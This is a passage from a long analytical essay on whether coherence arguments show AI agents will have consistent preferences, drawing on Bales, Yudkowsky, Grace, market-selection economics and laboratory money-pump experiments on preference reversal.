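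Another reason consistency offers limited protection, according to Bales, is that most exploitation works in other ways. Employers use economic power to exploit workers, fraudsters lie, better-informed investors profit from worse-informed ones, and states threaten other states with force. These methods can work on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, so an exploiter who finds that an AI is consistent can switch to one of them.

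An agent with consistent preferences can still be exploited in other ways, but these may be more expensive or riskier for the exploiter. Fraud and threats are often illegal, and better information takes work to get, whereas selling someone a series of things they agree to buy is usually legal. People lock their bicycles even though a thief could rob them at knifepoint instead. Bales himself concludes only that the benefit of consistency is smaller than it seems, not that it is zero.

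### Company boards

Bales offers company boards as rough evidence that inconsistency can survive fierce competition. Suppose three directors have to choose between X, Y and Z:

- Alice prefers Z to X, and X to Y.
- Bob prefers X to Y, and Y to Z.
- Carol prefers Y to Z, and Z to X.

A board of three directors can vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X, even if each director's own preferences are consistent. Many boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either such inconsistency causes few real problems or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the problems.

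Suppose a broker tries to money-pump the board by charging the company a fee each time it switches between suppliers X, Y and Z. The company currently uses X. Alice and Carol outvote Bob to switch to Z. Bob and Carol then outvote Alice to switch to Y, and Alice and Bob outvote Carol to switch back to X. The company has paid three fees and is back with its original supplier.

But the broker will find it hard to do this twice. All three directors can see that the company has X and less money, which they all think is worse than having X and more money, so they could agree unanimously to stop. The taxi traveller isn't made up of consistent members who could make such an agreement. Boards also keep minutes, set their own agendas and can refuse to reopen a question, so they have much the same protection as an agent that remembers what it has given up.

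They may not need this protection often. If three directors each rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is one in 18. If the options lie along a single scale, such as the size of a budget, and each director prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal, no cycle can occur.

The example therefore supports the claim that a decision-maker with inconsistent preferences can survive competition. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI with circular preferences would survive, because a board's survival may depend on its sensible directors and its rules of procedure. Shareholders may also want several directors voting by majority so that no single person controls the company, but a developer has no such reason to want an AI with circular preferences.

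Bales's other example is democracies. A government's preferences change when a new party takes power, so over several elections a country might move from Z to Y, from Y to X, and from X back to Z. Real losses are easier to find in this example. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. Even if none of them tries to thwart the others, they waste a lot of effort, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the core business the next. Democracies probably suffer similar losses even when no one exploits them. If so, they survive despite these losses because the benefits of elections are greater.

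### What consistency costs

Making an AI's preferences consistent also has drawbacks, the simplest being that the work could have gone into something else. In Bales's example, a developer who worries about an AI losing money might do better to teach it about the stock market. Bales admits that developers could avoid this trade-off if they had enough resources to improve everything at once, but he doubts that they will have enough.

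Avoiding inconsistency also takes computation. An agent that distinguishes 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states to consider, and each additional fact doubles that number. Bales reports an argument that maximising expected utility is therefore intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Merely behaving as if it maximised expected utility doesn't help, because the agent must still solve the same problem in some other way to produce the right behaviour. The agent can make the problem manageable by grouping similar states together, but then it will miss some differences that matter. It can also approximate, but then it will sometimes be inconsistent.

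More intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, so more of its preferences can conflict. Bales calls this suggestive, which seems about right. An animal that cares about only a few things has few opportunities to contradict itself, but it may also lose out in many ways unrelated to consistency.

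The most surprising drawback he identifies concerns AI systems that design their successors. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and considers building a successor with consistent preferences. Any consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. But the original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this swap as paying to make things worse. If the AI cares about what happens and not about who causes it, it therefore has a reason to keep the inconsistency. This reason may not be decisive, because the original AI could itself pay for three swaps that return it to the option it started with. But it counts against Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will remove their own inconsistencies.

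A comment on *Agency and Coherence* describes a trade-off between consistency and speed. One agent is always consistent and takes 1 unit of time for each step of a task. Another takes 0.99 units but makes an inconsistent move on 1% of steps. The faster agent's chance of completing *n* steps without an inconsistent move is 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5% for 68 steps and just under 50% for 69. If the two agents race and any inconsistent move means defeat, the faster one is more likely to win a race of up to 68 steps.

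This result depends heavily on the rules of the race. Because the winner takes everything, the careless agent would win just as often if it were only 0.01% faster. The comparison changes if agents gain from the total work they do. If an error only means repeating the step, the careless agent makes an average of 1/0.99 attempts at each step, and each attempt takes 0.99 units of time, so it takes exactly 1 unit per completed step, the same as the consistent agent. If an error ruins the whole task and the agent finds out only at the end, the careless agent falls behind on any task longer than one step. On tasks of 68 steps, it completes only about 51% as many as the consistent agent in the same time.

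The commenter adds that the calculation no longer works once a consistent agent can exploit the inconsistent one. The 1% error rate holds only if steps come up without regard to the agent's weaknesses, and an exploiter could keep presenting the steps that the agent gets wrong. But consistent exploiters could take a long time to appear if fast and careless agents win the early races.

### Inconsistencies that do no harm

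Arbital acknowledges a loophole in Yudkowsky's argument. Some predictable inconsistencies might not harm an agent, so removing them wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. Yudkowsky describes these as inconsistencies that can't be used to make the outcome worse for the agent or to make it spend resources it would otherwise have kept.

How big a concession this is depends on which offers we consider. If an inconsistency is harmless only when no possible series of offers could exploit it, the exception is small. It covers gaps in preferences, provided that the agent remembers what it has turned down, and some agents that make plans and stick to them, but not the taxi traveller.

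If an inconsistency is harmless whenever the agent's actual offers don't exploit it, the exception is very broad. It covers the traveller with only one taxi route, and people with Allais preferences who can't switch lottery tickets halfway through a draw. Because repairs take some computing power, it also covers many faults that could do damage but probably won't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will ever use a fault to take $1,000 from an agent. The expected loss is a tenth of a cent, so a one-cent repair isn't worth making.

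For predictions, the larger loophole seems to be the relevant one, because a loss that an agent neither suffers nor expects won't lead it to repair its preferences. Yudkowsky's argument still supports the useful advice not to rely on an advanced AI falling for a trick that people can describe in advance. It doesn't show that the AI will be consistent about choices it never faces.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky also acknowledges a weak point at the end of the argument, where he moves from "we can't predict any specific inconsistency" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were consistent". He writes that he hasn't seen a relevant case where this fails. But it is a large step, because an editor who can't say in advance where the typing errors are in a thousand-page manuscript still shouldn't conclude that there aren't any. Yudkowsky's practical advice is more cautious. He says that a plan for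 building AI safely should not depend on the AI becoming consistent unless there are further safeguards, and that if safety required an inconsistent agent, building one might be possible, though difficult.

### From a loss to a change

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to repair its own inconsistency, including detecting the fault and being able to change its own preferences. These conditions are hard to meet, so an inconsistency may persist even if it causes regular losses. But the agent's creator, or someone else with power over it, might meet similar conditions. A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI can compare their accounts, notice that they all waste money in the same way, and retrain them, even if no single copy could find the fault.

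Creators, however, want an AI to act on their preferences, not necessarily to be consistent. Grace gives the example of an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. An AI that always values red balls more on Tuesdays can be consistent, but its owner still has a reason to change it. Creators may even want an inconsistent AI. If Alice, Bob and Carol want an AI that carries out every vote of their board, they are asking for one that will sometimes have circular preferences.

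Grace also considers competition, which gives consistent agents some advantage over inconsistent ones. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone noticing the inconsistency, because agents that waste less end up with more. But other strengths can outweigh it. An AI that loses 1% of its income to inconsistency but earns 5% more through better forecasts will outgrow a consistent rival.

Nobody knows how strong the pressures toward consistent preferences are in general. Grace points out that they haven't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still insist on their inconsistent choices in the Allais problem. She doesn't think this settles what will happen with AI, because well-designed computers have quickly achieved things that took humans a great deal of biological and cultural evolution. Humans may also have faced pressure to be inconsistent, since hypocrisy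 can be useful to a social animal.

Bales makes the weaker claim that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards approximate consistency, especially in situations they are likely to encounter, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Because AI systems will operate among humans, they might behave like expected-utility maximisers in most of their dealings with people, without doing so everywhere. The arguments on both sides seem compatible with this claim.

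Bales's claim and Yudkowsky's have the same implication for taxi rides, but Bales's gives much less reason to expect consistency in rare situations. This matters for the predictions that first drew AI safety researchers to the argument. An AI may make millions of purchases before anyone tries to shut it down, and the losses that made it consistent about purchases may not have made it consistent about shutdown. Exploiters could narrow the gap between common and rare situations because, as Bales notes, an adversary could target any exploitable preference, even one that ordinary events would never expose. How far they would narrow it depends on how much it costs to find such preferences and how much they can earn from them.

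## What economic models say about inconsistent traders in markets

How much an exploiter can earn from an agent's mistake depends on who else is selling. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, the economist David Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because sellers in a competitive market charge everyone the same price. But if the person thinks that only apples from Laibson's farm will save them, and Laibson knows this, he can charge them almost $10 million.

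Laibson has another example, in which the consumer has inconsistent preferences rather than a false belief. It shows how competition can stop a money pump.

### A consumer who changes her mind

The consumer lives for three days and has present bias, which here means that she gives everything after today half weight. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the meals she eats on each day, she tries to maximise:

- ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1
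- ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2
- ln c₃ on day 3

Because of the logarithms, each extra meal on the same day adds less than the one before. On day 1, she cares equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 she cares twice as much about that day as about day 3. A utility function describes her preferences on any single day, but the functions for different days conflict. She is also naive, because on day 1 she expects to still care equally about days 2 and 3 when day 2 comes.

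She starts with three meals for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3, or (3, 2, 1). Suppose a single arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profits, makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer each day. On day 1 she would like to have the same number of meals on days 2 and 3, so the arbitrageur offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). By her day-1 preferences this is just as good as what she has, so she accepts, trading six meals for 5.83.

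On day 2 she has 1.46 meals for each remaining day, and now wants more today. The arbitrageur offers her 1.84 meals today and 0.92 tomorrow, which she again finds just good enough to accept. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 meals on the three days, less on every day than she had at the start. The arbitrageur has kept a third of a meal, or about 5.6% of her food.

| | One arbitrageur each day | Competing arbitrageurs |
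|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Total meals | 5.67 | 6 |

The taxi traveller could keep going in circles until the money ran out, but this consumer can lose only once from each change of mind, and she changes her mind only once. She would lose nothing if she foresaw tomorrow's change of mind, because she would know that she would undo any equal split she bought today. Laibson shows that the cheapest offer she would then accept is (3, 2, 1) itself, which leaves the arbitrageur no profit.

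### Why rival arbitrageurs protect her

The naive consumer also loses nothing if arbitrageurs compete. If one offers 5.83 meals for her six, a rival will offer 5.9, and the bidding will continue until she gets six for six. On day 1 she then chooses (3, 1.5, 1.5), the best division of six meals by her day-1 preferences. On day 2 she changes her mind and divides the remaining three meals into two for day 2 and one for day 3, so after two trades she is back at (3, 2, 1) with no meals lost.

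Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. In such an equilibrium, supply equals demand at the going prices, everyone chooses what they judge best, and nobody can set prices. The theorem also assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of a stream of consumption is a sum with one term for each day. It holds however wrong consumers are about their own future behaviour.

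In the example, meals on different days always trade one for one, so every swap is between bundles of equal value. She could still lose if the price moved between her trades. If she gave 1.2 day-2 meals for each day-3 meal on day 1, and could get only 0.8 day-2 meals for it the next day, she would lose 0.4 day-2 meals on each day-3 meal she traded back. But anyone who foresaw the price change could profit from it, and their trades would tend to bring the two prices together.

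The theorem undermines an old argument in economics. According to Laibson, economists reason that since we rarely see anyone being money-pumped, few people can have preferences that make them vulnerable to it. But in a competitive market we would see no pumps even if everybody had inconsistent preferences of the kind the theorem covers. Likewise, if an AI trading agent has never lost money to a pump, this may only mean that it has always traded where several counterparties wanted its business.

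A record of what the consumer ate might not reveal the inconsistency either. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study people whose tastes change but whose consumption fits a single, unchanging utility function. Laibson's consumer is one of them. Whatever the prices, she spends half her budget on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3, as she would if she had always maximised 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃. This result depends on her utility being logarithmic. Laibson and Yariv find that inconsistent preferences in general lead to different market outcomes from consistent ones, and they show how to test for the difference.

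Time-separability excludes, for example, a smoker whose enjoyment of today's cigarettes depends on how many they smoked yesterday. Selden and Wei point out that people with changing tastes are generally open to money pumps. They offer another way to rule pumps out, which is to require that a single utility function fit what the person ends up consuming.

The taxi traveller is outside the theorem too, because no sum of daily utilities can describe a circular ranking. Selden and Wei cite a 2013 result by Gabrieli and Ghosal that a competitive equilibrium may not exist when preferences over time aren't transitive. Competition would still help the traveller. If a ride costs a driver $8 to provide and many drivers want the fare, the price should fall from $50 to about $8, and a full circuit would cost about $24 instead of $150. The traveller's $150 would then last six circuits, with about $6 left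 over.

### Losses that competition leaves in place

The taxi fares are a transaction cost, and transaction costs weaken the theorem even for the consumers it covers. Suppose each trade uses up a twentieth of a meal in paperwork. The naive consumer loses this much on day 1 when she evens out her meals and again on day 2 when she reverses the change, so she ends with (3, 2, 1) minus a tenth of a meal. Nobody has exploited her, and competition can't push the fee below the cost of the paperwork. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people mispredict their own behaviour. A consumer who knew she would reverse a trade tomorrow wouldn't make it today.

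Free trade can also make the consumer worse off by her own standards without reducing what she has in total. Laibson's example starts her with (2.5, 2, 1.5). In a competitive market she again ends with (3, 2, 1). That is six meals both before and after, with more on day 1, so it isn't a Dutch book. Yet she prefers the original bundle whichever day you ask her:

- On day 1, she thinks the extra half-meal today isn't worth losing half a meal on day 3.
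- On day 2, she has the same meal today and less to look forward to.
- On day 3, she simply has less to eat.

This happens even if she foresees everything. She knows that if she leaves her meals alone on day 1, she will trade on day 2 and finish with about (2.5, 2.33, 1.17). On day 1 she considers that worse than (3, 2, 1), so she moves some of the food to day 1 before her later self can trade it. She could try to buy a contract that forbids her to trade on day 2, but Laibson notes that a third party might offer to undo it, and that an irrevocable contract is dangerous for anyone who might have made a mistake. Someone who checked only her total resources, as one would when checking an AI agent's accounts, would find no loss.

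Competition may also fail to remove hidden fees. Laibson explains this with a model of banks he developed with the economist Xavier Gabaix. As an invented example, suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $90 in extra charges they didn't anticipate, and the other half avoid the charges by taking $20 worth of trouble. Banks compete until they make no profit, so they charge $55 for the account and recover the other $45, on average, from the extra charges. Naive customers pay $145, while careful ones pay $55 and take $20 worth of trouble, for a total of $75.

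A rival bank could advertise the trick and offer an account for $100 with no extra charges. But a customer who understands the advertisement does best by staying with the old bank and avoiding its charges, for $75. The rival has then paid to educate people and gained no customers. Naive customers fail to foresee the charges, which is different from having circular preferences, but they still lose money every year in a market with no monopolist.

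Laibson's discussion of noise suggests another weak point, which is that rivals can bid away an exploiter's profit only if the customer recognises the better offer. Suppose shoppers misjudge the value of each product by a random amount and then buy whichever looks best. If the errors are spread evenly over some range, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 cuts the markup over cost by 99%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the same increase cuts the markup by only about half, and even with a million sellers it is still 32% of what it was with 10. With some other patterns of error, adding sellers doesn't change the markup.

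Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one person who has already bought it, and who buy if that person did well. A seller could exploit this rule by offering them bad lotteries. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that these people can also be exploited through speculative market trading in an asset with no intrinsic value.

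### How traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth

Even if competition keeps prices fair, bad traders might lose to good ones until the good ones own nearly everything. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2002) traces it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who argued in the 1950s that irrational firms and traders would go out of business and leave the market to those who behave as if rational.

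*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) uses a simple model to show how the wealth moves. Suppose Ruth and Sam bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Ruth correctly thinks heads has a 50% chance, while Sam thinks it has a 70% chance. Each has $100 to invest and divides it between heads tickets and tails tickets in proportion to their own beliefs, as logarithmic utility requires. Each winning ticket pays $1.

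Ruth spends $50 on each kind of ticket, and Sam spends $70 on heads and $30 on tails. The price of a heads ticket settles at 60 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, and a tails ticket costs 40 cents. If the coin lands heads, Sam collects $116.67 and Ruth $83.33. If it lands tails, Sam collects $75 and Ruth $125. Sam therefore loses a little over $4 on average in the first round.

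The ratio of Sam's wealth to Ruth's gets multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after tails. One of each multiplies it by 0.84. If half the tosses are heads and they both save the same fraction of their wealth each round, this is what happens:

| Tosses | Sam's share of the wealth | Price of a heads ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.0 cents |
| 10 | 29% | 55.9 cents |
| 20 | 15% | 53.0 cents |
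| 50 | 1.3% | 50.3 cents |
| 100 | 0.02% | 50.0 cents |

Wealth shares in this model follow the same formula as probabilities in Bayes' rule, as if someone had started with even odds between Ruth's theory and Sam's and updated on each toss. But the price can't end up more accurate than the best-informed trader. If all the traders are wrong and equally willing to save, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken estimate.

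Saving matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ ρₛ ln(ρₛ/ρ′ₛ)

- β is the trader's discount factor, meaning how much they value the next period relative to this one. With logarithmic utility, it is also the fraction of their wealth that they save.
- ρₛ is the true probability of outcome *s*.
- ρ′ₛ is the probability that the trader gives it.

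A trader's survival index is the natural log of the fraction of wealth they save each round, minus the relative entropy of their beliefs, which measures how far those beliefs are from the true probabilities. Relative entropy is zero for correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes next to nothing. Suppose Ruth and Sam bet on a fair coin. Ruth believes the chance of heads is 50%, so her relative entropy is 0, while Sam believes it is 70%, so his is 0.087. If Ruth saves 90% of her wealth each round and Sam saves 99%, her index is −0.105 and his is −0.097. Sam eventually owns almost everything, and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs about 70 cents because his beliefs set the price.

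This model is weaker evidence about coherence than it might seem, because Sam's probabilities are wrong but consistent. They add up to 100%, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) state the hypothesis as one about which expected-utility maximisers survive, so everyone in the competition is already consistent. Sam is ruined because somebody else knows more, which fits Bales's argument that most exploitation doesn't need inconsistent victims.

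An inconsistent trader could do better than Sam. Suppose we add to the model a trader named Tess, who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 60% chance. A bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her. But in this market a heads ticket and a tails ticket together cost only $1, and she only decides how to divide her money. If she divides it in proportion to her probabilities, she puts half on each side, like Ruth, and does equally well.

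Blume and Easley report that their 1992 paper, which studied markets where everyone saves at the same rate, found that wealth need not end up with investors who choose as if they maximised expected utility with correct beliefs.

### When mistaken traders survive

The coin market is complete, meaning that people can bet on every outcome that matters. Blume and Easley (2006, *Econometrica*) prove that only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in complete markets. They also show that this can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk may matter too and people with worse beliefs can drive out people with better ones.

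An investor with mistaken beliefs can end up richer than one with accurate beliefs if the mistake makes him save more. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and can invest only in a fund that grows by 5% a year. One knows the growth rate and saves 90% of her wealth each year. The other thinks the fund will grow by 20%, so he saves 95%. (Optimism can also make people save less, depending on their utility function.) After 50 years, he is about 15 times as rich as she is. If the market were complete, she could sell him tickets that pay only if the fund grows by 20%, and he would lose money on them.

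Markets for most of what an AI agent does are very incomplete. Nobody sells contracts on whether a coding agent will prefer one software library to another next week, so a rival who knows the agent's preferences are inconsistent has no way to bet against it.

Taking too much risk can also increase a trader's wealth. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders" who misjudge how risky investments are. Investors who underestimate the risk of shares hold more of them, and shares tend to earn more than safe assets. If safe assets return 1% a year and shares 6% on average, an investor with 80% in shares averages 5%, while a more careful one with 40% in shares averages 3%. De Long and colleagues show that noise traders can be almost certain to end up with a large part of total wealth, even though they take excessive risks and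 consume more.

That result depends on the noise traders not affecting prices. Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues take prices as given, and so don't analyse the full equilibrium. They contrast this with Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 analysis of the full equilibrium, in which, among equally patient traders, only those whose forecasts are or become correct survive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kind of market to model. A small investor in a huge market is closer to De Long and colleagues' case, while a trader whose mistakes move the price is closer to Sandroni's.

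Even where mistakes do move prices, other traders may be afraid to bet against them. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues 1989) gives an early model of this problem, known as limits to arbitrage. Suppose a share is certain to be worth $100 eventually, and noise traders have pushed its price down to $90. If you borrow to buy it and the noise traders become gloomier, the price may drop to $70 just when your lender wants the money back. Because rational traders can't predict what the noise traders will believe next, they bet cautiously, and the price can stay wrong even when there is no doubt about what the asset will pay. In this model, the noise traders earn higher expected returns than the rational traders despite their mistakes.

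This should protect some inconsistent agents more than others. An exploiter who can complete the whole cycle of trades in a minute runs little risk. If the exploiter has to wait a week between trades, the agent may no longer want the next swap, or its developer may have replaced it with a new version, leaving the exploiter with something bought only to resell. An agent whose inconsistencies change unpredictably is therefore harder to exploit than one that makes the same mistake every time.

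### The classroom stock market

These models are relevant to an argument from an online discussion of Shah's objection to coherence arguments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked readers to imagine a pretend stock market in a class of bratty teenagers. The teenagers want the ticker to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 or 666, and don't care about finishing the lesson with lots of fake money. Byrnes predicted that the market would have many obvious arbitrage opportunities, and concluded that coherence theorems apply only to agents that care about the right kind of outcome.

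The reply was that these students would quickly run out of money, and that players who follow consistent procedures would come to dominate the trading. On this view, trading in a market tends to become more coherent even if no player aims for this, because some players will by chance trade more sensibly than others.

Suppose there are 30 students with $1,000 each, and the teacher will buy back every share for $50 at the end of term. If 29 of them want the ticker to show 69, the remaining student can sell them shares at $69 and make $19 on each. The 29 have $29,000 in total, so they can buy about 420 shares before they run out of cash and can no longer keep the price at $69. If the class has one student who is willing to sell and has plenty of shares, the reply is right about the price.

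If nobody in the class trades anywhere near $50, however, no student who gains money will correct the price. Some will get richer by luck, but they will also spend their winnings on 69 or 666. Chance variation helps only if it produces at least one player who sticks to a sensible strategy, since in Blume and Easley's model the market never does better than its best trader. Correcting the price also takes time. Sam still had 29% of the wealth after 10 tosses, and a lesson may end before the better traders have won much.

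The sensible student also faces the risk that De Long and colleagues describe. Suppose she has no shares, so she borrows 50 and sells them at $69, planning to buy them back for less. The sale brings her cash to $4,450. If her classmates then decide that $666 is a funnier price, buying the shares back will cost her $33,300. She would be bankrupt even though she was right about what the shares were worth, so a cautious student might not bet against the silly prices.

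The reply also depends on traders not getting new money. If the teacher gives everyone another $1,000 each Monday, and the students can't borrow against it, they can keep buying shares at $69 all year. An AI agent that trades with its own savings could go broke like the students in the reply, but one whose owner renews its budget every month could keep making bad trades for as long as the owner kept paying.

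Whether the students have lost anything depends on what they want. Those who wanted to see 69 on the ticker once got what they wanted, and they didn't care about the money they spent. Those who want to see it every day will need money tomorrow, so they have a reason to stop wasting it even if they never come to value money for itself. This gives the reply some force against Byrnes, because agents with strange goals often need ordinary resources to pursue them. Byrnes answered that debates about AI are about whether the agent will care almost only about outcomes, and the market models can't settle that because they take each trader's preferences as given.

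Running out of money doesn't make the students more consistent either. In all these selection models, only traders' wealth changes, so the market price could become perfectly sensible even though 29 of the 30 students kept the same preferences.

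## Laboratory experiments that money-pumped people

Economists have run money pumps on volunteers to test whether people learn from their losses, which the traders in the economic models cannot do. These experiments exploit an inconsistency called preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

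The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave the first experimental report of the effect. A typical pair of bets looks like this:

- The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

The safe bet is worth $3.86 on average and the long shot $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but ask for more money for the long shot when they price each bet separately. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of this research, reports that when Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payoffs, 32% of responses followed this pattern and 5% followed the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the odds, but don't adjust far enough, which inflates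 the price of the long shot much more than that of the safe bet.

Economists doubted the finding. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments to discredit it but ended up confirming it. The usual reversal appeared in 29% of responses when people received a flat fee and in 26% when their earnings depended on their answers.

Experimenters often ask people for the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, then draw a random offer. Anyone whose price is at or below the offer sells at the offer, and everyone else plays the bet. This gives people a reason to price honestly. If a bet is worth $3 to you and you ask for $5, you could miss a $4 offer that you would have preferred to the bet.

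But without an exploiter, these mistakes cost very little. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in a repeat of Grether and Plott's experiment cost about 0.6 cents per decision, partly because only one of each person's 18 decisions counted for money. For a decision that did count, the cost was about 12 cents. Braga objects that this method finds only the smallest loss compatible with the answers, and that the true loss could easily be four times as large. That would still be only about 50 cents, which people might not notice when the outcome also depends on a gamble.

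A preference reversal also doesn't always involve a circle of preferences. In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between each bet in a pair and a sum of money picked for that pair. They then looked at 620 reversals in which the sum fell between the person's prices for the two bets. Only 10% of these cases involved circular choices. In 66%, people had overpriced the long shot, taking the sum instead of a bet they had said was worth more. A counterparty who could only offer swaps involving that sum could have pumped people only in the 10% of cases that were circular. In the rest, the counterparty would have had to hold people to the prices they stated.

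### A pump without warning

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, held some subjects to the prices they stated. Every subject chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run. One group did only this. In the other group, the experimenters said they were free to make any transactions consistent with the subjects' answers, but did not mention a money pump.

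Suppose a subject in the second group chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter then:

1. sold the subject the long shot for $5,
2. swapped it for the safe bet, which the subject had said they preferred, and
3. bought the safe bet back for $3.

The subject had lost $2 and owned neither bet. Subjects went through one round of this, for real money, for each pair on which they had reversed. Braga gives the results:

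| | First run | Second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | −11% |
| Reversals per person, pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | −34% |
| Average gap between the two prices, no pump | $4.79 | $3.41 | −29% |
| Average gap between the two prices, pump | $3.27 | $1.77 | −46% |

The average subject in the pump group was therefore exploited about two and a half times before the second run. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap suggests that subjects lost an average of roughly $7.90 in the first run and $2.80 in the second.

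Reversals became both less frequent and smaller, but practice alone seems to explain much of the fall in size, since the gap also shrank by 29% in the group that was not pumped. The pump had a clearer effect on frequency, although the pumped group started with more reversals, so its steeper fall left it only slightly below the other group, at 1.60 against 1.68. Some of that fall may have occurred only because the group's first run was unusually inconsistent. After losing money several times, the pumped subjects still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

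### Repeating the pump until it stops working

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made it much harder for subjects to miss that inconsistency lost them money. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each. Anyone whose prices contradicted their choice was immediately money-pumped, lost real money, and then answered again about the same pair. This was repeated until their answers were consistent, and then they saw the next pair.

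On the first pair, 29 of the 83 people reversed. They needed an average of only 1.7 rounds to become consistent. The number who reversed on their first try fell to 16 on the second pair and 7 on the third.

The overall decline doesn't show that losing money taught people to avoid reversals on new bets. For that, we need to compare people who had already been through the pump with people who hadn't:

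| | Reversed after an earlier loss to the pump | Reversed with no earlier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second pair | 5 of 29 (17%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| Third pair | 1 of 40 (3%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

On the second pair there was hardly any difference. This comparison is somewhat biased against finding an effect of the pump, because the 29 had just shown that they were prone to reversals and the 54 had not. By the third pair, the people who had lost money reversed less often than the others, although the numbers are small. If the seven reversals on that pair had been distributed at random, a difference at least this large in the same direction would have occurred about one time in 15.

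Chu and Chu's subjects learned faster than those of Berg and colleagues, but they could also avoid losses more easily. They never played any of the bets, so their prices didn't have to match what they thought the bets were worth. Someone who chose the safe bet could avoid losing money by pricing it at $4 and the long shot at $3, or at $400 and $300. Braga points out that the subjects' preferences about the bets didn't affect what they earned. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to give consistent answers when inconsistent ones cost money, but they could do this without having consistent preferences.

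### Whether consistency spreads

If losses make people consistent only about the choices that were exploited, an exploiter would have to work through their preferences one by one. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested whether the consistency people learn under market-like discipline carries over to a setting without it.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, explain that the effect carried over to new, hypothetical bets, on which nobody could lose money, and even to bets whose prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. This is stronger evidence of transfer than Chu and Chu's third pair, where another loss was still possible.

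In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren found the same effects without taking any money, by teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples. So people can change their answers without being exploited even once if somebody explains money pumps to them. This gives some support to Omohundro's idea that an agent could repair a weakness before anyone exploits it, although these people didn't have to discover the weakness for themselves.

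The habit that spread seems to have been fairly specific. Cherry and colleagues found that people stopped reversing by lowering the prices they stated, and Loomes and colleagues reported that this mainly affected the long shots. People could also have avoided the losses by keeping their prices and choosing the long shot, so the pump alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences they keep. In the follow-up, people also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the preference-reversal tasks, where the price didn't conflict with a second answer. Not paying much for long shots is a useful rule that prevents most preference reversals, but it wouldn't stop the taxi traveller from paying to go round in a circle.

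### When nobody runs the pump

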